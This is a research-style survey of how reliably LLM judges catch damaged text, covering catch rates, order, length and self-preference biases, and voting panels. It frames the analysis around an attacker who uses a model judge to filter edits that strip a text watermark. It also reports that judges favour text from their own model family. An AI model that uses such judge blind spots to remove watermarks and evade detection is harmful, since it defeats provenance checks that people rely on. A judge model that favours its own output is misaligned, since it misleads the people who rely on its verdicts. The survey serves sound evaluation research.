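A direct test would use one model to judge answers from another that writes clearly better. Suppose expert readers, without knowing which model wrote what, give the stronger model's answers an average of 80 out of 100 and the weaker model's 60. Before the weaker model judges the stronger model's answers, researchers would damage some copies by known amounts, make harmless edits to others, and have several readers confirm the effect of each edit.

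If the model caught nearly all of the five-point drops in quality and rarely rejected a harmless edit, it would be recognizing quality that it can't produce, which is what the theorem requires of an attacker. If it noticed only drops of 20 points or more, it would judge no more finely than it writes, and the attacker would gain little from using it as a filter. Sandcastles has human labels on edited texts, which are part of what this test needs, but it doesn't grade the damage by size or measure how well the judges themselves write.

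To learn whether models' ability to check text improves as fast as their ability to write it, researchers would have to repeat such a test with each new pair of models, using fresh texts from the stronger one. A fixed set such as JudgeBench wouldn't work, because its answers stay the same while the models that judge them improve.

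## Which kinds of damage judges notice and which they miss

Researchers have run a simpler version of that test since at least 2024. They take a good text, damage a copy in one known way, and check whether the judge gives it a lower score. They don't need to know exactly how good the original is, because the damaged copy should score lower either way.

### What makes such a test fair

Language models usually make the damaging changes and don't always do it properly, so someone has to check that the damage is real. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes explained the error it was supposed to insert but left it out of the text. Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce 16 rule-breaking records of agents' work, and a person had to correct 14 of them, mostly because GPT-4o's safeguards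 interfered. Without such a check, some "damaged" copies may be as good as the originals, and a judge that correctly scores them the same loses points.

The test also needs harmless control edits, to expose judges that mark down everything. Which edits are harmless depends on what the judge is asked. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses and asked judges which of two people, if either, each response supported. At a realistic level of noise, Gemma 4 12B and GPT-5.4 changed between 0.7% and 2.1% of their verdicts, depending on the type of noise, while Llama 3.1 8B changed between 4.3% and 12.3%. Those changes were errors because a typo has no bearing on whom a response supports, though the same typos would count as damage if the judges had been asked how well written the responses were.

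Judges can also change their verdict when they see the same text a second time. In a check reported in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two judges reviewed edits they had both approved, with the texts in a new order, and approved 86% to 94% of them again. Such judges would reject roughly one text in ten even if none were damaged, so a catch rate means little without that baseline.

### The founding study

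In the best-known test set of this kind, by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo answered several hundred prompts and then damaged its own answers in 22 ways. Six of these affected long-form writing, six factual accuracy, five instruction following, and five mathematical reasoning. Seventeen graduate students compared the damaged answers with the originals and decided which of the damaged ones deserved a lower score.

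Of the 2,400 answers the paper describes as damaged, 1,884 have real damage and 516 are harmless controls. Some controls were failed attempts at damage that the students had marked as harmless. The others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked only a sample of them.

The researchers tried three main ways of prompting a judge. In the first, the judge scored the original and the damaged answer separately, and a lower score for the damaged answer counted as a catch. In the second, it compared the two side by side, and a catch required choosing the original in both orders. In the third, it scored the damaged answer with the original as a reference, and any score below a perfect 10 counted as a catch. The table shows the percentage of damaged answers that GPT-4-Turbo caught with six of the eleven prompts. The last column shows how often, with the same prompt, it did not penalize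 a harmless edit.

| Way of asking | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 27% | 33% | 29% | 78% | 83% |
| Score with an explanation | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 71% |
| Score with a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 96% |
| Comparison, verdict only | 27% | 48% | 17% | 64% | 93% |
| Comparison with a named criterion and rules | 36% | 58% | 39% | 68% | 72% |
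| Score with the original as reference | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 63% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues report that judges missed more than half of the damage on average, even with the best models and prompts. This fairly summarizes the results for the ten prompts without a reference. By the published counts, GPT-4-Turbo missed an average of about 59% of the damage across those ten, ranging from 48% with the best prompt to 69% with the worst. It missed 21% when it was given a reference.

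The other judges did worse without a reference. When each scored single answers and explained its score, GPT-4-Turbo caught 52% of the damage, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43%, Claude 3 Opus 31% and Llama 3 70B 24%. (These figures also come from the counts, because some of the printed miss rates for Llama are above 100%.)

The rubric may have performed poorly more because of its scale than its instructions. It had only three grades, so damage changed the judge's score only when it was severe enough to lower the answer by a whole grade. Expanding the scale to five grades helped slightly.

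The control column matters most for the reference method. With the original as a reference, Llama 3 caught at least 95% of the damage in every group, but it also withheld the perfect score from 87% of the harmless edits. A judge that never awards a 10 would catch all the damage by this measure. GPT-4-Turbo's improvement is more convincing, since it marked down 79% of the damaged answers and 37% of the harmless ones.

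### Missing an error and forgiving it

Results vary widely within the four groups in the table. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time and explained its scores, it caught 90% of the answers with broken coherence, but only 43% of those with grammatical errors, 25% of those with events or steps in the wrong order, and 20% of those with misspellings. Among factual errors, it caught 54% of the statements reversed in meaning and 41% of the altered numbers.

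The judge did better on mathematical errors. It caught 77% of the wrong calculations, perhaps because a judge can redo a calculation and compare the results. It caught only 56% of the answers in which the working was right but the final figure was wrong.

Some of the misses may be errors that the judge detected but penalized lightly. With the original as a reference, GPT-4-Turbo gave 72 of the 100 misspelled answers a 9 out of 10. It apparently detected the mistakes and deducted one point for them, which many editors would accept. Without the reference, it gave most of these answers the same score as the originals.

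The judges' explanations partly support this reading. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the explanations in cases where GPT-4-Turbo hadn't lowered the score. About 15% of them mentioned a mistake, so in those cases the judge had detected a problem but left it out of the score, either deliberately or by mistake. The other 85% appear to be oversights. For someone filtering edits, the damaged text gets through either way, but the distinction affects the remedy, because an instruction to penalize every error can only help with errors the judge has noticed.

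Missing material is hard to catch for a different reason. Nothing left in the answer is false, so the judge has to work out what should be there. When researchers removed an important fact from an answer, GPT-4-Turbo lowered the score 36% of the time. When it compared both versions using a named criterion and rules, it caught only 13% of the omissions and called both answers acceptable in about half the cases. Even with the original labelled as the reference, it caught only 48%.

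One kind of damage made the judge more likely to prefer an answer. The researchers altered 81 answers so that they made unwarranted assumptions about what the user had asked for. In the same kind of comparison, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the damaged version in 65 cases. The students may have been too strict about what counts as an unwarranted assumption, but if they were right, GPT-4-Turbo did worse than chance on these answers.

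### Newer judges

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, tested three judges newer than GPT-4-Turbo and its 2024 rivals. They used a tool that either damages an answer or adds a requirement to the question that the answer doesn't meet. Either Qwen 3.8 Max or Kimi K3 made the changes, and the table gives the results for each. The judges graded answers to MT-Bench questions on a scale of 1 to 10 and marked solutions to school mathematics problems right or wrong.

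| Judge | MT-Bench: damage caught | MT-Bench: verdict changed by a harmless edit | Mathematics: damage caught | Mathematics: accuracy on unaltered solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65%, 69% | 12%, 12% | 49%, 68% | 98%, 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63%, 65% | 6%, 6% | 41%, 55% | 97%, 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47%, 53% | 3%, 2% | 10%, 9% | 90%, 91% |

The MT-Bench figures look somewhat better than GPT-4-Turbo's, partly because the scoring rule was lenient. Any drop in the grade after damage counted as a detection, while a harmless edit could move the grade by a full point without counting as a change. The two studies also used different kinds of damage, so comparing them doesn't show how much judges have improved. DeepSeek's results varied with the type of damage, and it missed every answer that broke a formatting requirement.

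In mathematics, DeepSeek judged 98% of the original solutions correctly but missed between a third and a half of the damaged ones. Its high accuracy on the originals may mean little if most of them were correct. Some of the changes may also have left the solution correct, since only a model checked them. DeepSeek's catch rate shifted by 19 points when a different model made the changes, which suggests that the damage varied a good deal.

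Dev and colleagues did have people review the altered texts in their small tests. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about the misuse of AI, their four judges, from 2024 and 2025, gave the expected verdict on average for 83% of the unaltered copies, 58% of the paraphrases and 50% of the responses rewritten to reverse the verdict. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the judges changed their verdicts almost as often when only the wording changed as when the substance did. On HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful responses, they gave the expected verdict on 63% of the reversed responses, but on only 68% of the unaltered ones, so most of their failures on the reversed responses may have nothing to do with the damage.

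*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a judge without involving people. A program damaged ten reference answers in each of four languages by cutting off the ending, shuffling the sentences, altering numbers, removing names, or padding the text with repeated sentences. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, then compared each damaged copy with its original. Excluding ties, it preferred the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its verdict stayed the same when the order of the two texts was swapped for only 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones.

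KC gives separate results only for padding, so readers can't tell whether the judge found shuffled sentences harder to spot than altered numbers. Some answers labeled as degraded may also be undamaged. The published totals imply that every answer went through all five procedures, and the number-altering step would leave an answer without numbers unchanged.

Khomiakov and Frellsen had GPT-5 mini label the sentiment of increasingly corrupted text. Accuracy fell most on Yelp reviews, which have five possible labels, and least on IMDB film reviews, which have two. Part of that difference arises because a model that is only guessing is still right half the time when there are two labels. The results show that heavy damage stops the model from reading a text correctly, but not that the model would give the text a lower grade.

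*Decodability Is Not Validity* reports the best catch rates. The researchers needed judges to filter edited texts, much as a watermark remover would. They planted known errors in edits that two judges had already approved, using 50 edits for each error type in each setting. Garbled wording and changed occupations got past both judges in at most 10% of cases. Some errors that reversed an opinion also got through, mostly in mixed reviews where the planted phrase changed one point but not the overall opinion.

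Several features of that test may have helped the judges. Both had to approve each edit, and they could compare it with the source text and assessed fluency separately from other changes. The planted errors were also fairly obvious. Human labels showed broadly similar results for errors that nobody had planted. The approval rule rejected 84% of the edits that had failed, and 94% of the edits it approved were correct. A judge seems to filter errors much better when it has a narrow task and can see the source than when it grades an answer from scratch.

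### What the judge gets to see

Judges can't detect some errors from the text alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user asking what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

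The researchers measured the effect on 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. Any errors in the claims were natural, not planted. The researchers scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims it flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

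The two ranges are far apart, and the choice of judge made little difference to either. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but all three judges were close to chance without the source. This is what one would expect if the evidence isn't in the text. A model's own knowledge can sometimes make up for the missing source, as it could with the dough answer, but it can't supply the contents of a particular document.

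A judge without the source often flags too much. On 632 sentences from news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the true ones. When it was given the article, it flagged only 31% of the true sentences, and the share of false sentences it caught fell by about eight points. In this case, someone filtering edits with the source would have kept much more good text and let through slightly more bad text. The source helped much less on long documents (scores rose from 0.689 to 0.700 for one set of summaries), where the judge seemed unable to use it.

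Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the material, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. Placing the right document among ten irrelevant ones did little harm, but replacing it with the wrong document raised the number of false alarms per good answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that giving a judge a correct reference answer helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when many are. On the news summaries, a judge with the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct summary written by a person reduced this to 0.618, and the summary alone gave 0.552, which is no better than giving the judge neither. Two good summaries can select different facts, and the judge tended to treat anything missing from the human one as an error. On questions with a single right answer, the correct answer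 alone gave 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the background material and 0.645 for neither.

This matters for edited text, where the judge normally has the original and can use it as a reference. The original is only one of many acceptable versions, which hardly matters for a light edit because almost every sentence has an obvious counterpart. But a judge that relies on the original may reject a good, thorough rewrite for being different. GPT-4-Turbo's results in the 2024 study fit this, because both its catches and its false alarms rose when it had the original as a reference.

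### Word choice, voice and structure

These tests all concern errors that someone could point to, but writing can also get worse without containing a mistake. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and weakened each one by hand. One version replaced distinctive words with common ones, so that Morrison's "spiteful" became "mean". Others flattened the rhythm, removed the imagery, made the voice neutral, or broke up the sentences. Two reasoning models scored every version out of 10, DeepSeek R1 five times and QwQ once.

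| What the edit weakened | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Making the vocabulary plainer lowered scores less than a fifth as much as making the voice neutral, and about a seventh as much as breaking up the sentences. DeepSeek often listed precise word choice as a strength of good writing in the reasoning it generated before scoring, but its scores barely changed when plainer words replaced the precise ones. The other effects depended heavily on the author. Making the voice neutral lowered the score by 5.7 points for Woolf and 0.4 for Orwell.

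It is unclear whether the judge was wrong about vocabulary, because Moëll had no human readers for comparison, and people might also think that "mean" does little harm. The passages are also famous, and a judge that recognizes *Beloved* may score it partly on reputation. In a related experiment, DeepSeek named the author or the work for four of five literary openings. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, since the same passages lost several points when all the weaknesses were combined, but it could have reduced the smaller losses.

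The vocabulary result matters because most text watermarks, including the green-list scheme, work by changing word choice. If judges in general give vocabulary as little weight as these two did, they will tend to underestimate the damage done by a watermark or by someone who swaps words to remove one. The single-word edits in Sandcastles, which the reward model mostly approved and readers mostly rejected, are consistent with this.

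Five passages and two judges are a small sample, and a watermark doesn't systematically replace rare words with plain ones. When a watermark's substitution creates a factual error, as "releases" does in the dough answer, the catch rates for factual errors apply.

### Catch rates by kind of damage

The GPT-4-Turbo percentages below come from the 2024 study's tests in which the judge scored one answer at a time and explained its scores. No other study in this report gives separate results for so many kinds of damage. Newer judges may do better.

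| Kind of damage | How much the judge caught | Judge | What extra information did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling | Grammar 43%, spelling 20% | GPT-4-Turbo | With the original as a reference, 89% and 86% |
| Garbled wording | At least 90% | Two judges together, in *Decodability Is Not Validity* | The judges already had the source text |
| Wrong facts | 41% to 54%, depending on the type of error | GPT-4-Turbo | With the original as a reference, 91% to 100% |
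| Claims that contradict a document | Balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 | Three judges, in the tests by Kumar and colleagues | With the document, 0.775 to 0.795 |
| Omissions | Removed facts 36%, incomplete answers 57% | GPT-4-Turbo | With the original as a reference, 48% and 68% |
| Coherence and order | Broken coherence 90%, wrong order of events 25% | GPT-4-Turbo | With the original as a reference, 98% and 34% |
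| Word choice | Average loss of 0.41 points out of 10 | DeepSeek R1 | Not tested |
| Voice | Average loss of 2.34 points out of 10 | DeepSeek R1 | Not tested |
| Inconsistent tone or terminology | 42% | GPT-4-Turbo | With the original as a reference, 63% |

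## How order, length and a judge's own style sway its verdicts

A judge can also make errors unrelated to the quality of the text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reserve the word "bias" for these errors. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 only when that answer comes first is biased, whereas one that accepts it in either position has made an error about quality.

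Three biases matter most when a judge compares an original with an edited copy. The judge may be swayed by which text comes first, which is longer, and which is more like its own writing. The two texts are often close in quality, so a small bias can decide the verdict.

### Which text comes first

The usual test for position bias is to swap the order of the two texts and see whether the verdict changes. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which it does. Norman and colleagues also report a position bias score, which is how far the first text's share of wins is from one half. A judge that picks at random has a flip rate of about half and a score near zero, while one that always picks the first text flips on every pair and has a score of 0.5.

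The 21 judges' scores on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Coming from a good family was no guarantee, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125. The table adds flip rates for some of the judges:

| Judge | Position bias score, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
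| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

MiniMax and Qwen flipped about equally often on MT-Bench, but their position bias scores suggest that MiniMax's flips went in both directions and Qwen's mostly in one. The scores are harder to interpret than the flip rates, though. By the stated formula, a judge that never declares a tie can't have a score above half its flip rate, yet Qwen's is slightly above its whole flip rate. Ties may explain this, because if a tie counts as a loss for the first text, a judge that often declares ties will seem to favour the second.

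Harder comparisons usually produce more flips. The average flip rate across 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, although the two steadiest judges flipped less on JudgeBench. Repeating the question without swapping the order would not reveal the problem. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts when it saw a pair again in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found similar rates on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The weakest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, flipped on 32% of the pairs. Four releases of MiniMax flipped on 12% to 15%, and the newest, M2.7, still flipped on about one pair in seven. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to flip less often, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate.

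Some judges do far worse. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had compressed versions of four older open models compare answers to 194 prompts. The models' verdicts flipped between the two orders on 55.4% of the pairs, and Gemma 2's flipped on 78.8%. Random guessing can't explain rates this high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

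### What to do with a split verdict

Swapping the order exposes a split verdict, but someone still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose an invented judge must pick one of two texts. When an edit is harmless, it picks whichever text comes first 70% of the time. When an edit does damage, it picks the edited text 40% of the time if that text comes first and 10% of the time if it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the error rates are:

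| Procedure | Harmless edits rejected | Damaging edits approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once, edited text first | 30% | 40% |
| Ask once, edited text second | 70% | 10% |
| Ask twice, reject the edit if the verdicts split | 79% | 4% |
| Ask twice, call a split a tie and approve the edit | 21% | 46% |

Every row uses the same judge. If half the edits do damage, 84% of approvals are correct when splits are rejected, but only 63% when they count as ties. Rejecting splits suits a filter that can wait for another candidate. Someone who would rather not lose good text can count them as ties, but this lets through more damage than either method that asks only once.

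A third rule is to average the judge's scores from the two orders. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points to whichever text comes first, and an edit has made the text 0.3 points worse. The edited text will be 0.2 points ahead when it comes first and 0.8 behind when it comes second, for an average of 0.3 behind. A text with a harmless edit will be 0.5 ahead and 0.5 behind, for an average of zero. Averaging therefore distinguishes the two edits, even though both produce a split verdict.

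This works only if the bonus is about the same in both orders and the judge gives fine-grained scores. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, every split verdict averages to one half, the same as a tie. Random variation will also push about half of the harmless edits slightly below zero, so the filter needs a small tolerance, which will let through damage of that size.

None of these rules helps much if a judge usually changes its verdict when the order is swapped. If Gemma 2 did so as often on edits as it did on answers from different models, nearly four in five verdicts would depend on the rule for splits.

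### Whether longer texts win

Length bias would lead a judge to approve a damaged text because the edit also made it longer. If someone changes "traps" to "releases" in the dough answer and adds "This is an important part of baking", the extra sentence explains nothing but might lead the judge to approve the edited answer. A judge could also reject an edit that trims a wordy answer because the result is shorter.

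Published figures for length bias seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that length had become a much smaller problem than in 2023, but warned that this applied to one set of instructions and one way of measuring.

A correlation across ordinary pairs shows whether longer answers tend to win, but not how lengthening a particular answer would change the verdict. If the longer answers in the set are slightly worse, a judge that favors length could have a correlation of zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction, so the differences between these judges mean little.

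Yang and colleagues instead added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers. Their measure of the effect was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. Because the content stays the same, this test is better evidence that length itself changes verdicts. Some of the effect on Qwen may be general instability, since that model chose the better answer on LLMBar only 46% of the time. The test can't show how often length decides ordinary comparisons, because most long answers contain more than padding.

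JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built, is harsher because it sets length against quality. A model rewrote pairs of answers so that the better one became shorter and the worse one longer. A second model then kept only the pairs in which it still agreed with the human preference, which left 291 of 500. The benchmark reports the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

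| Judge | Length set against quality | Better answer moved from first to second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork V2 reward model (Qwen3 8B version) | 12.5% | Not applicable |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.8% | 15.5% |

A judge can resist order bias and still be swayed by length. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini were among the steadiest judges when the order of the answers changed, but length made them lose between a fifth and a third of their correct verdicts. Reward models score each answer separately, so order can't affect them, but length can.

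These rates probably overstate the bias. Shortening a good answer can remove something useful, and only a model checked that nothing useful was lost. Judges also change some verdicts for no clear reason. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so many of its changes offset each other. GPT-3.5 went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times.

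The three sets of results are compatible if most current judges have a weak preference for length. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for an extra paragraph. That bonus won't change the verdict between two chatbot answers that differ by two points, but it will make the judge prefer an edited text that is a paragraph longer and 0.1 points worse than the original. Edited texts are usually close in quality to their originals, so the padding test is a better guide to how judges compare them than the MT-Bench correlations.

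Length bias also varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three judges but not in a Skywork reward model, which agrees with Skywork's low rate on JudgeBiasBench. Such a model can still be a poor filter, since a Skywork reward model approved every edit in Sandcastles.

The simplest precaution is to pad some originals with empty sentences and see whether the judge prefers them. Training can also help. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had a misleading feature, such as extra length or a confident tone. For one small Qwen model, the share of correct verdicts that turned wrong across all the biases fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those pairs reduced it only to 20.7%.

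But that judge may have overcorrected. Training raised its accuracy on pairs with misleading features from 61.4% to 77.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 71.8% to 72.1%. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. This one may have learned that a long or confident answer is usually the worse one, which would lead it to reject good edits that add detail.

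### Whether judges favour their own writing

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer isn't enough to show self-preference bias. As *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a strong model may pick its own answers because they are better.

Awuni and colleagues show that the simple comparison can be misleading. They tested for preference toward a judge's own model family, without showing any judge its own output. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more support than it gave other families' answers, while Yi's judge showed almost no preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest. Across families, the simple preference scores had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

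The better comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Support here is the average result, with a win counting as 1 and a tie or split verdict as one half:

| Whose answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
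| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four model families, including Yi, favoured their own text. This preference didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for human preferences, but their two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items, so they could have missed small differences in quality. The true preference may also be larger than the table suggests, because more than half the pairs had split verdicts, which counted as one half for each side.

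Familiarity is probably one reason judges prefer text from their own model family. On average, the judges assigned tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity caused 61% of the preference, since some other factor could make same-family text both more probable and more appealing.

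Another explanation is that a model makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing. A model that gets a question wrong will tend to approve the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for a similar model's wrong answers to the same questions. If a judge picked its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the extra five percentage points would count as self-preference.

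Judges may also identify work as their own, correctly or not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written text, which kept writing style out of the comparison. Self-preference disappeared when no label showed who had made a selection. When the researchers added labels, judges raised their scores for selections marked as their own and lowered them for those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

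Hiding authorship is therefore an easy remedy, though it can't remove a preference that comes from familiar wording. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also found that labels affected judges' verdicts and explanations when the texts stayed the same. Making the judge write down its evidence before choosing reduced the effect. People can also exploit such weaknesses to manipulate a judge.

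More capable models still seem to show self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models, led by Jinming Yang, in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results for six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

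Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, so the quality of the models' output can't explain their preference for it. The preference could still come from poor taste rather than favouritism. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the project in which Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart too cluttered to communicate well, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. A model that rates crowded charts highly will prefer them no matter who made them. Having each model compare the human work with another model's equally flawed attempt would help separate the two explanations.

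### When the judge is related to the writer

In Zhang and colleagues' argument, the attacker can use the watermarked model to judge edits to text that the model itself wrote. Self-preference should bias the model towards the original, so it would reject more good edits and approve fewer bad ones. This would slow the attacker down but make each approval more reliable.

If the judge instead shares a family with the model that rewrites the text, it should favour the edited version and approve more damaging edits. This bias probably depends on how much of the text has changed. Awuni and colleagues' differences of 3 to 8 points came from whole answers written by models from different families, whereas a lightly edited text is still mostly the original model's words. As edits accumulate, more of the text comes from the rewriting model, so the judge may become more lenient as the text drifts from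 the original.

When the writer, the rewriter and the judge all come from one model family, these preferences should partly cancel out. But a green-list watermark changes word choices, which may make the watermarked text less familiar to the judge than an ordinary rewrite. A judge that favors familiar wording could then prefer the rewrite even if it is slightly worse.

Sandcastles has weak evidence of self-preference. When judging edits of its own text, the fine-tuned Llama had higher approval precision than a GPT-4o judge of the same design, but it rejected more good edits. A judge that favoured its own originals would produce this pattern, but a stricter judge would also do so. Running related and unrelated judges on the same edits, as Awuni and colleagues did for answers, would help distinguish between these explanations.

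### Why a panel helps less than it seems

A majority vote among several judges can reduce the effect of one judge's biases. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The vote doesn't help when the same misleading sentence leads all three to the wrong verdict.

Yang and colleagues describe this with a beta-binomial model. Each item has its own probability q that a judge gets it right, and q varies from item to item around the judges' average accuracy p. The correlation ρ between the judges' errors determines how much it varies:

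q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 0, q is about the same for every item. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly 1 for some items and nearly 0 for the rest, so the judges succeed and fail together. A panel of three is right when at least two of its members are, and averaging over all items gives

panel accuracy = 3 × (average of q²) − 2 × (average of q³)

Take p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7. The average of q² is p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.752, and the average of q³ works out at 0.7255. The panel's accuracy is then 2.256 − 1.451 = 0.805. Two extra judges have added half a percentage point:

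| | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.7 | 80% | 80.5% | 80.7% |

If their errors were unrelated, all three judges would be wrong together on 0.8% of items, but with a correlation of 0.7 they are all wrong on 13%. Correlated errors also weaken a rule that requires unanimous approval. If two judges each approve 20% of damaged texts, both would approve the same text in 4% of cases if their errors were unrelated, but in 15% with a correlation of 0.7.

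The correlation in this example is realistic for repeated calls to one judge. Yang and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax on LLMBar, and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Their formula predicted the accuracy of panels made of repeated calls to within two percentage points, whereas the usual formula, which assumes unrelated errors, was typically off by eight or nine. With Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy was 46.3% for one vote, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five. Voting should slightly hurt a judge that is wrong more often than right, so even this small gain may be due to chance.

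Mixing different models on a panel helps less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues' mixed panels also performed worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been unrelated, although the team didn't report a correlation for these panels. They also had pairs of judges debate. Qwen3 4B reached 89.7% accuracy after debating GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The team couldn't rule out that unreadable replies had affected the debate results.

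Agreement among a panel's judges is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People were apparently judging something other than the word count. Adding more model judges would make the panel's ratings steadier but no closer to the human ones.

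Biases are easier to balance when they differ between judges. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. When choosing judges for a filter, it is useful to test every candidate on the same set of texts with known damage and pick judges that miss different ones.

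## What happens when an imperfect judge filters text repeatedly

Repeatedly proposing changes to a text and keeping the ones a judge approves is a selection process. Generating code until a version passes its tests and removing a watermark through random edits are other examples. The quality of the result depends on the judge's error rates, the quality of the proposals, and how long the process runs.

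### One approved change

Suppose a share p of the proposed changes is good, meaning that they preserve quality. The judge approves a good change with probability T and a bad one with probability F. The share of approved changes that are good is then

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If p = 0.8, T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, then out of every 100 changes, the judge approves 72 of the 80 good ones and 6 of the 20 bad ones, so 7.7% of its 78 approvals are bad.

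The same calculation is easier with odds. Good changes outnumber bad ones 4 to 1 before judging, and the judge is T/F = 3 times as likely to approve a good one, so good changes outnumber bad ones 12 to 1 among those approved. A better source of changes therefore helps as much as a better judge. If only one change in four were good, this judge would approve as many bad changes as good ones.

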